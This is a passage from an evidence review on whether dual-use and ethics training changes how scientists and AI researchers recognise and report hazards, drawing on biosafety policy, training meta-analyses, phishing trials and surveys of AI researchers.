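At the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey, members of the biosafety committee took an online module on dual-use research and then began assessing research protocols for possible misuse. The module came from a biodefence research centre in the south-eastern United States. Most awareness courses rely on scientists remembering the lesson if they ever encounter a hazard. The New Jersey committee could apply it to the next protocol it received, without waiting for a scientist to come forward.

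The university's medical school is now part of Rutgers University. The handbook for Rutgers' biosafety committee now requires a dual-use review of every protocol the committee handles, including those that federal policy doesn't cover, and makes the committee responsible for keeping the university community aware of the subject. Nancy Connell, who co-wrote an account of the New Jersey case, chairs the medical school's dual-use committee, according to IAP's *Nancy Connell*, so she knows the system well but isn't an independent judge of it.

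In May 2025, Rutgers added dual-use steps to its software for biosafety protocols and grant applications (Rutgers, 2025). That same month, the federal government withdrew the policy that had prompted the change. A university can keep such steps in its forms after a federal rule ends, but a scientist trained under the old rule may reasonably assume that the duty has ended too.

The New Jersey case is a good argument for training people who have an immediate use for it, but it doesn't show how much the module contributed. A committee told to assess every protocol would have begun doing so without a course. To measure the module's effect, someone would need to give the same protocols to trained and untrained members and compare their judgements with those of outside experts.

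On its page *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) Committee*, NIH similarly asked members to complete the same module and read the 2003 National Academies report. None of the 404 in-house projects in the 2012 count was designated as of concern. That doesn't prove the module was useless, because the projects may have been safe or some members may not have taken it by then. According to the page, the committee can also help a scientist reduce the risk well before publication if it spots a concern early, so a committee that did this well might have few cases left to count.

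*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a similar combination, with standard screening questions in biosafety and ethics application forms and compulsory training for committee members, lead scientists and research students. It also suggests faster reviews for low-risk projects, to reduce bottlenecks and what it calls oversight fatigue. This seems sensible, since a committee that spends most of its time on harmless protocols may start approving them without much thought.

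### Unreported laboratory accidents

Accidents should be easier to report than dual-use hazards, because someone who spills a culture or pricks a finger usually knows it has happened and doesn't have to imagine how a stranger might misuse a result. If people still don't report accidents, the reason must be something other than failure to recognize them.

The Thai laboratory inspections found careless habits but hardly any accident reports, which suggests that some accidents go unreported. But careless habits don't always cause accidents, so the inspections don't show how many went unreported. An anonymous survey of staff would give a second count to compare with the official one. Blood tests could also detect some infections that nobody had reported or even noticed.

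A laboratory that trains its staff to report accidents may look more dangerous as a result. If it had ten accidents a year and staff reported two before the training and six afterwards, its recorded accidents would triple without any change in safety. A manager who treats that increase as a failure will discourage staff from reporting.

A larger safety team may make reporting easier. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American biosafety and biosecurity staff, of whom 520 gave full or partial answers. Staff at institutions with larger teams reported more effective ways to report rule-breaking, such as anonymous hotlines and forms. This is only a correlation, and safety staff may overrate systems they run. The larger teams also tended to work at institutions that did more high-risk research, and those institutions may have had more incidents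 to report and more money for hotlines.

The survey also raises doubts about how well safety staff can deal with a misuse concern. Of the 407 who answered, 50 didn't know whether their workplace did research covered by the federal dual-use policy. Only 17 of 295 spent more time on biosecurity than on biosafety. A scientist worried about misuse may therefore end up talking to someone who mostly deals with spills and protective equipment. However, about half of the academic respondents said their workplace also reviewed experiments that the federal policy didn't cover, compared with 28% in commercial organisations. A national count based only on the federal definition would miss those reviews.

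### Why scientists report or keep quiet

A legal duty to report probably has a strong effect on the number of reports, because it can force people to consider a question they would otherwise skip. It also specifies what to look for. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the definitions in the American policies of 2012 and 2014 would both have captured the H5N1 experiments. A scientist planning a similar project under those rules could easily have seen that it required review. The rules were less helpful for hazards unlike those they listed, and good teaching should matter most for these.

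Knowing whom to tell also helps. The botulinum researchers found several agencies to consult, but many scientists have no such contacts. Even an obvious recipient is not always enough. In the national laboratories survey, none of the three reviewers who saw a security risk in a manuscript told an editor, though they were already writing to one. Having a reporting channel may not be enough in AI companies either.

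Scientists who report on their own work may stay silent because they fear delay. Under the 2026 policy, federal reviewers should aim to finish within 90 days, which is a long time for someone on a short contract. Some scientists have already waited longer. In May and June 2025, NIH issued notices on identifying and suspending potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the projects identified under those notices would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements for the new policy. By then, some scientists had been waiting for about a year. Anyone who saw this happen to a colleague has good reason to hope that their own project falls outside the definition. Some of the Swiss scientists similarly told Oeschger and Jenal that competition for funding and recognition discourages people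 from volunteering information about risks.

Fear of delay may have discouraged some authors from raising concerns about their own manuscripts, but it can't explain all the low counts. Editors and reviewers lose little by holding up somebody else's manuscript, yet the journals flagged hardly any. It is more likely that editors had no clear policy, failed to recognise hazards or saw very few hazardous papers.

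Fear of blame could lead scientists to report too much or too little. Under the 2026 policy, scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected case of dangerous gain-of-function research could lose their funding and be barred from federal life science money for up to five years, and so could their university. Cautious scientists may report anything that looks remotely risky. But someone who discovers a problem after months of work may fear that reporting it will expose an earlier mistake. The policy requires them to stop work at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. Scientists would find it easier to comply if they could expect lenient treatment for reporting promptly.

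None of the available records isolates the effect of education. The journal and funder figures don't show who had taken a course, the New Jersey committee was trained at the same time as it took on its new task, and the 2026 policy introduces training alongside penalties. Universities could still test the new American training by introducing it in randomly chosen departments a few months before the others, while applying the same reporting duty to all. Independent experts could then re-review unreported projects in both groups, and the difference in missed hazards would be a fair estimate of the training's effect.

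## Controlled studies of ethics, safety and security training

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of biosecurity awareness training, or any other study that compares trained scientists with similar untrained ones closely enough to show what a course changed. The National Academies' *Gaps, Needs, and Potential Remedies* reports that participants at the Warsaw workshop on dual-use teaching wanted organisers to plan evaluation from the start. To assess students, they suggested exam questions, surveys before and after a course, and essays or group work, none of which requires an untrained comparison group.

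Organisers of dual-use courses could copy the randomised trial described in *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013). It ran in 2010 with university staff and with current and prospective members of research ethics committees. Everyone attended two two-day seminars during a semester, and the organisers randomly assigned each person to one of two online programmes to test whether working on cases by email added anything. This design can compare formats without leaving anybody untrained, but it can't show what the seminars achieved, because everyone attended them.

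For now, the best evidence comes from controlled studies of research ethics courses, phishing exercises, workplace safety training and programmes that encourage hospital staff to speak up.

### What an effect size means

Studies use different tests, so researchers who want to combine them convert each result to a standardised effect size:

effect size = (trained group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation

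The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it is 10 points on a test, an effect size of 0.5 means a gain of five points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would then do better than about 69% of untrained people, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. When a study has no untrained group, researchers compare people's scores with their own earlier ones, so the effect size includes any gain from practice at the test.

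### Research ethics courses

Universities often teach dual-use issues within research ethics courses, so these courses are the closest comparison. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Antes and colleagues pooled the results of 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest effect overall. A 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues found an average effect of 0.78 on knowledge, but only 0.39 on moral reasoning and 0.25 on moral judgement.

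Both included courses that had little to do with research, such as professional ethics for nurses. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2021) kept only courses on research ethics and integrity, which left 30 studies of learners from school pupils to working researchers. It also excluded studies that measured only people's satisfaction or how much they thought they had learned. The average effect was 0.52.

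Katsarov and colleagues then sorted the courses by how they dealt with ethical problems. Some courses taught theory without practical problems. Others had learners analyse cases intellectually, and others asked learners to work out what they would do themselves and how emotions and pressure might affect them.

| What the tests measured | All courses | Theory only | Detached analysis of cases | Working out what to do oneself |
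|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Judgement about what to do | 0.41 | Too few results | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Attitudes, noticing problems, and actual or planned behaviour | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The two kinds of course differed most in their effect on judgement. After the more personal courses, the average learner did better than about 74% of the comparison group. After detached analysis, the average learner did better than only about 55%, a gain small enough that it could have been due to chance. Many teachers consider detached analysis the best approach, and a good deal of dual-use teaching resembles it. For example, scientists in a seminar might discuss whether the Australian team should have published the mousepox paper, which was someone else's decision. An exercise in which they find a similar result in their own data a month before a grant deadline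 would be closer to the courses that did best.

However, nobody randomly assigned teachers to these formats. Katsarov and colleagues compared different courses, so the more personal courses may also have had better teachers or more motivated students. The difference in judgement is based on 11 results for one format and 12 for the other.

### Practice, length and feedback

Courses that used role play had larger effects than courses that used case discussion, both on knowledge (1.01 compared with 0.61) and on judgement (0.62 compared with 0.33). Many courses used several methods at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either method.

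Courses that used more cases had larger effects on knowledge. The effect was 0.91 for courses with eight or more cases, about twice that for courses with none. For judgement, however, courses with eight or more cases had an effect of only 0.33, compared with 0.85 for courses with one to four. The 0.85 is based on only three results, too few to conclude that fewer cases are better. Working through a few cases thoroughly may help judgement more than covering many quickly.

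The evidence on course length is also mixed. Watts and colleagues found that courses of less than eight hours did better than those of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suspected that this result was misleading, because short courses tend to test knowledge, which is easier to improve than judgement. That is probably part of the explanation, but in their own data, too, courses of 20 hours or more had an effect of only 0.20 on judgement, and shorter ones did better. Long courses did have the largest effect on the combined measure of attitudes, noticing and behaviour, at 0.72 compared with 0.34 for courses under five hours. A single lunchtime seminar may therefore be too short to change how scientists see their responsibilities, but making a course longer does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

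Feedback on exercises made surprisingly little difference. Courses that gave it had effects of 0.69 on knowledge and 0.41 on judgement, almost the same as the averages for all courses. Feedback could still be useful, since organisers of some other courses may have given it without reporting it, and its quality surely varied.

Courses in which learners applied ethical guidelines had an effect of 0.81 on knowledge, compared with 0.43 where teachers covered the guidelines superficially. For judgement, the three results from courses without guidelines averaged 1.08, compared with 0.37 where learners applied them. Katsarov and colleagues had predicted that guidelines would not improve judgement, partly because people with a clear rule can defer to it instead of thinking for themselves. This could be a problem for dual-use training built around official lists of worrying experiments, because a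 scientist who learns the list may recognise everything on it but stop looking for other hazards.

### Noticing problems and acting on them

The ability to notice an ethical problem is the outcome measured in these studies that is closest to what awareness training is meant to teach. The average effect across thirteen results was 0.42, which is respectable, but participants knew they were taking a test about ethics.

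The average effect on behaviour was even larger, at 0.69, but it was based on only five results from 121 people. Katsarov and colleagues included planned behaviour and people's confidence in their ability to act, not just real conduct. One measure was whether people answered a questionnaire carelessly. The figure is therefore weak evidence that ethics courses change what happens in laboratories.

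van Loon, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?*, found 162 articles that evaluated such courses or developed tests for them. Most used tests that nobody had described as validated, meaning checked to see whether they measure what they are supposed to. Only 15 tests specific to research came with any published evidence of their quality, and just two of these asked about behaviour. One asks junior researchers how often their laboratory head does certain things, which could be useful for detecting change but still relies on what people say.

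None of the 15 tests came with evidence that the same person would get a similar score on two occasions if nothing had changed. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether a lower score a year later reflects forgetting or an unreliable test. Most evaluations avoided the problem by testing people only shortly after the course. Van Loon and colleagues recommend following people for three months, one year or two years.

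The tests also barely cover misuse. van Loon and colleagues looked for questions about ethical concerns with new biotechnology and other technology, and found none. One test does include a question about what a scientist should do on discovering that findings could have serious unintended consequences. Anyone who wants to trial dual-use training will probably have to develop a new test first.

### Training and scientists' own misconduct

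Anderson and colleagues (2007) looked at conduct more directly in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...*, using US survey answers from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers with NIH support. Respondents reported whether they had received research ethics training and mentoring, and whether they had engaged in eight kinds of problematic behaviour.

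Early-career researchers with training were more likely to admit to problematic handling of data. Mid-career researchers who had received both separate ethics courses and ethics teaching within other courses were less likely to admit to cutting corners, misusing funds or breaking policies. Lab Online's headline, *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), is a much stronger conclusion than the survey allows. Training may make people more honest about their mistakes, or better at recognising them. Universities may also have sent people to training because of problems in their field or laboratory. The survey compared eight kinds of behaviour, and if those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one apparent link about a third of the time.

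Mentoring was more consistently associated with conduct among early-career researchers, but the direction depended on the kind of mentoring. Researchers were less likely to report engaging in problematic behaviour if their mentors had discussed ethics and research with them or given them personal support, and more likely to if their mentors had taught them about finances and professional survival. The survey can't show that mentors caused either difference, but a supervisor's advice on how to get ahead could plausibly affect conduct more than an ethics class does.

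A randomised experiment with scientists was also discouraging. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* gave 201 American researchers a short writing task. Half of them got a version meant to make them want to act consistently with their ethical principles. All of them then rated research practices that fall short of fraud. The intervention did not make the practices seem less defensible or reduce people's willingness to use them, and there were signs that it encouraged rationalisation. The task took only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about full courses, but it suggests that reminding scientists of their principles may lead them to conclude that they already live up to them.

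Ethics teaching can change some conduct. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which university students who attended classes on the ethics of eating meat later bought less meat. In the original trial, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while a comparison group that had studied charitable giving stayed at 52%. The researchers used receipts rather than the students' own accounts. However, the students faced an easy choice several times a week and could act on it without anyone's permission. They also gave up much less than a scientist who stops a promising experiment.

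Results from business schools are less encouraging. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) found that focused workshops for professionals did especially well, but also found serious problems with many of the evaluators' measures.

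### Phishing exercises at work

Studies of phishing training offer better evidence on conduct, because an employer can send staff simulated scam emails and record who clicks. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues published *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which reports a trial with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated scams over eight months and randomly assigned employees either to see training material whenever they fell for one or to see none.

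The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower, or about one fewer failure for every 59 emails. The content of the email mattered far more, with about 2% of recipients falling for a message about an Outlook password and about 31% for one about holiday policy. Failure rates also had no detectable link to how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual course.

One reason is that three-quarters of people spent a minute or less on the material. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later. Interactive lessons may work better, but people who finish a lesson are probably more careful to begin with.

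*Phishing in Organizations*, a 2022 paper by Daniele Lain and colleagues, reported a worse result. In a 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees of one company, those who saw a training page after clicking on a phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones. A button for reporting suspicious emails did more good than the training, because employees kept using it throughout the trial and their reports helped the company spot new scams quickly.

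An earlier trial had more positive results. In *School of Phish* (2009), Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues tested similar training on 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University. Trained volunteers still did better 28 days later, and a second lesson helped further. Because they had chosen to take part, they may have read the lessons more carefully than busy hospital staff would, so the same format may fail when an employer imposes it on everyone.

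### Hands-on safety training

In a 2006 meta-analysis, *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods*, Michael Burke and colleagues pooled 95 studies with nearly 21,000 workers to compare lectures, videos and pamphlets with more active training. In the most active formats, workers watched a skill being demonstrated and practised it. These formats had about three times as much effect on knowledge as the most passive ones, and they were also associated with fewer accidents and injuries.

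A stricter review of occupational health and safety training, published by Lynda Robson and colleagues in 2012, included only randomised trials and found 22. The trials gave strong evidence that training improved how people worked, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. There was also not enough evidence that a single session of highly active training changed behaviour more than a single passive one. The large advantage that Burke and colleagues found for highly active training may therefore depend partly on repeated practice, or on differences between the workplaces that chose each format.

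These reviews are encouraging for biosafety, since a laboratory worker can practise cleaning up a spill until it becomes routine. They are less relevant to dual-use research, because much safety training teaches a known response to a known danger. The closest equivalent for misuse would be practising steps that don't depend on the details of the hazard, such as pausing the work, calling a named adviser and writing down the concern. Deciding whether a result is dangerous is much harder to practise.

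### Speaking up and reporting errors

Some scientists recognise a hazard and keep quiet, as the three reviewers in the national laboratories survey did. Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested whether training could help with a similar problem among anaesthesiologists, in a randomised trial published in *Academic Medicine* in 2016. Seventy-one anaesthesiologists took part in a simulated operation during which colleagues did questionable things. Half had first attended a workshop on why and how to speak up. The workshop made no significant difference to whether they spoke up, even though the simulation took place soon afterwards.

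Afterwards, the anaesthesiologists described what had kept them from speaking up. Their most common reasons included uncertainty about whether there was really a problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. Scientists who suspect that a colleague's work could be misused are likely to have all three reasons for hesitating. Training in how to phrase a concern does little to help someone who isn't sure the concern is justified.

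Hospitals have had more success when they combined education with changes to the reporting system. Sue Evans and colleagues reported in 2007 on a controlled study of hospital units in South Australia. Some units received education about incident reporting, more ways to report, a new system for handling reports and better feedback on them. Reports per 10,000 days of patient care rose by about 60 more in these units than in the comparison units. The study was not randomised, and the effect of education can't be separated from that of the other changes. It is still a useful contrast with the workshop, because staff had both a reason to report and an easy way to do it.

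The feedback in these hospitals also differed from that in an ethics course, where a teacher comments on how well learners did in an exercise. Hospital staff got replies to their incident reports, which showed them that somebody had read the reports. A scientist who reports a possible misuse risk and never hears back may not report the next one.

### Respected colleagues

Medical researchers have also tested whether influential colleagues can persuade professionals to follow recommended practice. *Local opinion leaders*, a 2019 Cochrane review by Gerd Flodgren and colleagues, covered 24 randomised trials, half of which followed people for about a year or longer. Programmes that used such colleagues typically raised compliance by about 11 percentage points. This effect was much larger than that of the phishing training, and it was a change in what professionals did at work. But the doctors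 usually had a clear recommendation to follow, such as giving a particular drug after a heart attack, whereas biologists have no comparable recommendation on which results are too dangerous to publish.

In research, the obvious opinion leader is the head of the laboratory. *America COMPETES at 5 years* examined research ethics training plans at American universities and found that none required principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to take part in their trainees' instruction, attend a course themselves or even know what the training covered. In 86% of the plans, trainees received the training only once. The universities therefore neglected repetition and the involvement of senior colleagues, which both have at least some support in the better studies.

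### From tests to rare hazards

Even a real improvement in noticing problems would lead to few additional reports. In the earlier hypothetical, one scientist in 50 meets a reportable hazard each year. If untrained scientists recognise half of these hazards, an effect of 0.42, the average for noticing ethical problems, would raise that share to about 66%. Among 1,000 scientists, training would increase the number recognised from 10 to about 13 of the 20 hazards they meet a year. This assumes that the gain on the test carries over fully to real work and doesn't fade.

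Identifying three more hazards a year might well justify a short course, given how much harm one of them could do. But if the course produced as small a gain as the phishing training, 1.7 percentage points, it would lead to about one more hazard being identified every three years.

Training people to spot phishing should be easier than training scientists to spot misuse hazards. Employees receive suspicious emails often, learn quickly whether they judged them correctly, and have nothing invested in an email being genuine. Scientists may meet a serious misuse hazard once in a career, may never learn whether they judged it correctly, and have months of work at stake. But a scientist planning an experiment has much more time to think than someone clearing an inbox, and can ask a colleague. The poor results of phishing training may therefore reflect haste, which is less of a problem in research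 planning.

To recognise a hazard in their own field, scientists must also apply what they have learned to an unfamiliar problem, which psychologists call transfer. The National Academies note that people are not good at connecting different fields of knowledge unless teaching specifically helps them to. The Academies suggest giving students and researchers several chances to apply what they have learned about dual use, in different courses or laboratories. On this view, scientists who have discussed only mousepox would benefit from a case in their own field and then an exercise on their own project.

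Scientists who practise on their own projects may use the exercise to persuade themselves that their work is safe, much as the writing task seems to have encouraged some researchers to rationalise. The ethics trials didn't test this risk. As a check, a colleague from another laboratory could go through the same project separately, and the two could then discuss the specific points on which they disagree.

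## What is known about teaching AI students and researchers

Many AI researchers worry that people will misuse AI, but surveys show little about whether researchers can tell when their own work creates a hazard. Universities have evaluated ethics lessons for computer science students, mostly by asking the students how interested or confident they felt afterwards. A few people have tried to change the minds of working researchers, with mixed results.

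### What worries AI researchers

In summer 2024, a team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and think the survey is the largest of its kind. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3,718 people answered in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

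O'Donovan and colleagues treat the last figure as a corrective to public debate about extinction. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but the survey measures priorities much better than awareness because the question asked for a single worry. Someone who wrote about unemployment may also have been thinking about biological weapons.

The answers about misuse were also vague. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people described a specific case. A typical answer was that AI is a powerful tool that could end up in the wrong hands. A biologist could say the same about biology and still be unable to identify a risky experiment.

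Specialists in AI risk rank weapons higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Each expert chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, listed as one risk, was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%.

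Older surveys suggest that researchers support safety work in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which 70% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. But of the 671 asked about other people's concerns about future risks, 55% thought these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the 2023 survey's questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task. This is a good reason to be wary of the survey's estimates of extinction risk, but it matters less for the question about research priorities.

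A 2019 survey found strong opposition among machine learning researchers to working on lethal autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suggests panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. Without them, it is hard to tell whether results differ between surveys because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered.

### Dual use in language research

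*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) asked people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, more detailed questions about misuse. The survey ran from April to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Only 48 of the 256 participants finished it. Most of the others got no further than the questions about themselves, so those who finished were probably more interested in misuse than their colleagues.

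Even in this group, 77% (about 37 people) said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% (about 22) thought about it often or always. Greene and colleagues found a similar gap among biologists. When Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. Another 22.7% picked tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they judged this.

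Few of the language researchers seem to have had any training to draw on. When given a list that included courses and training material, most said their institution had an ethics board. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they received. Kaffee and colleagues point out that ethical review tends to focus on a study's participants. A board might therefore approve an experiment that is harmless to volunteers without considering what others could do with the resulting model.

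### The drug company's toxic molecules

The best-known example of missing awareness in AI is the American drug company whose scientists had overlooked how their own models could be misused. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described the case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The company used a generative model to propose new molecules and normally steered it away from toxic ones. While preparing a talk for the security conference, the scientists steered it towards toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team did not make any of them.

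The scientists wrote that they had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these had nothing to do with people who worked on computers. They also called themselves naive. One of their co-authors, Filippa Lentzos, and Claire Marris had earlier criticised the portrayal of scientists as naive dupes.

Having to look for misuse in their own model made the difference for these researchers. They also published a warning, which is a stronger result than most evaluations of biosecurity courses have shown.

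However, this was one company, and the case became famous because the result was alarming. Other teams may have accepted similar invitations, found nothing and published nothing, so we can't tell from this case how often such an exercise works. The exercise also created a danger, because it left the company with a new list of potentially lethal molecules.

### Familiarity with severe risks

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts knew the ideas behind the debate about severe risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied.

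The experts knew much less about safety research than about ordinary machine learning. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. The paper's summary says only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who said they knew it at least fairly well.

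Still, about 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstated these risks.

Respondents who knew the safety terms were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But the link was weak. For the term "instrumental convergence", the correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The sample also included safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks because of the job they chose, which would create a correlation even if learning the terms changed no one's mind.

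Knowing the vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise a hazard. An engineer could explain instrumental convergence and still miss that a model has become good at helping people make a toxin.

### Ethics modules in computer science courses

Many universities now put short ethics lessons inside ordinary programming and AI courses, hoping that students will see ethical questions as part of technical work and encounter them several times during a degree.

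Harvard began one of the best-known programmes, and *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes its pilot. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) evaluates a similar programme at Northeastern University, and *Embedded Ethics in CS* covers ethics assignments at Virginia Tech. The University of Toronto has done the most to follow students over time, and the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three of its studies.

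| Programme | Who answered | When | Main result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard pilot | Students in each course | After each session | Over 80% in every course found the session interesting | Reaction |
| Northeastern | 189 students | Before and after the modules | Small shifts in attitudes | Learning |
| Virginia Tech | Students in three courses | Start and end of spring 2024 | Confidence in their knowledge rose in two courses | Learning, by self-rating |
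| Toronto, 2022 | Students in a second programming course | After two modules | Interest and confidence rose | Learning, by self-rating |
| Toronto, 2023 | Students who had modules in several courses | During the degree | More modules were not necessarily better | Learning, by self-rating |
| Toronto, 2024 | Students who went on work placements | After they had started work | Modules seemed to help with ethical situations at work | Behaviour, by self-report |

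The Harvard figures are as high as those for most biosecurity courses, but they are no better a measure of what students learned. In all but two courses, over 80% of students also said they would like more ethics in future computer science classes, which can help a department judge whether students will accept ethics lessons.

The Northeastern team published its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. But the team had no untrained comparison group and didn't test the students again later.

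Students can feel they have learned something even when their test scores fall, as happened in the Project 18 biosecurity seminars. A computer science student who feels more able to identify ethical problems may be right, but confirming this would require testing the student with a problem.

Comparison groups could also change the conclusions here. Engineering students who took a full-term ethics course improved more on a test of ethical judgement than those who had a single module, but neither group did significantly better than students who had no such teaching.

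The Toronto placement study is the most interesting of these evaluations because it covers real work. The researchers looked at whether students recognised ethical issues in their jobs, whether the modules had helped them respond, and whether the modules had led them to learn more about ethics on their own. The results were encouraging, although the team thinks the questions need more research. A student may believe that a module helped with a decision that common sense would have settled anyway. The employer or a colleague could give a second opinion, and might also know about problems the student missed.

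Toronto's 2023 result suggests that a few lessons spread over a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high. That would help departments with little time to spare, but judgement may need more practice than attitudes do.

The subject of a module also matters. Two of Toronto's published modules cover contact tracing and notifying people of exposure during a pandemic. Students have to weigh trade-offs and justify a choice, which are useful skills. But learning to weigh privacy against public health does not necessarily teach them to ask whether a model could help someone attack a water supply.

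### Doctoral training at Oxford

Oxford's doctoral programme in health data science gives students much more practice on their own work. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes three lecture courses on data rules, current ethical debates and responsible research. In their first year, students also complete two group challenges and two individual projects, and must assess the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year, they present an ethics assessment of their planned doctoral research to their supervisor and classmates.

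In class, students imagined themselves as the researchers in cases adapted from real projects. This is close to the more personal format that had the best results in the review by Katsarov and colleagues.

The evidence from Oxford consists of reflections by two second-year students, who were also the paper's first two authors. One described looking for ethical problems at every stage of a project, including the choice of a code-sharing website, where a researcher might accidentally publish a password that protects patients' data. The same student acknowledged that people who develop a seemingly harmless technology may not foresee its malicious use. The other wrote that ethical questions often have no best answer that a researcher can measure, which is awkward for people trained to optimise.

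These are signs of learning, and the project assessments gave the students a chance to apply it. But two students who helped write a paper about their own course can't represent their classmates, and another author co-directed the programme. The assessments were also compulsory, so completing one doesn't show that a student would do one in a job that didn't require it. Yuan and colleagues say they will have to wait to see whether the students become ethically responsible researchers. A follow-up could start by checking the doctoral theses to see whether any student changed a project after presenting its assessment.

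### Arguments put to working researchers

Field's survey included a small experiment. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short, randomly chosen passage, and rated the statements again. Some read the AI scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI, while others read Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies or a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A baseline group read a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

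Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field sees this as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent world views. Field may be right, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. If the groups were equal, each had about 22 people, too few to detect a modest change. The experiment is still evidence that a short handout does little, although it measured only learning, and only on the same day.

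Individual conversations may do more. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. The interviews covered the argument that highly capable AI systems might fail to do what their designers intended, with dangerous results. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals.

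Five to six months later, 86 of the researchers received follow-up questions by email, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new action at work. This is evidence about behaviour, with a very high response rate and a longer delay before following up than most biosecurity courses allowed.

The replies don't show what the 12 people did. Some may have changed a research project, and others may have read a paper. Researchers who had not accepted the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs, so such an effect did not necessarily mean more concern. There was no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed, and 2022 was an eventful year in AI, so other events may explain some of the reported changes.

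The interviewees were also unusual. Gates recalls a response rate usually below 5%, which favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help or wanted the payment. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people already interested in it. But friendly people may be inclined to tell an interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile.

The 15% is close to the 11% of attendees at the American national laboratories who said their seminar had changed their conduct. Both figures are self-reported and come from small groups, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If the interviews caused all 12 actions, each action took about eight interviews, which is a lot of effort unless some of the actions were important.

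Stated interest was a poor guide to action. During the interviews, 13 researchers said they might be interested in working on alignment, but none later reported doing anything new. With so few people, chance could explain this. But all 12 who did act had either said they weren't interested or not discussed the question, so an organiser who followed up only with those who expressed interest would have missed them all.

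### Who comes to a talk about AI risk

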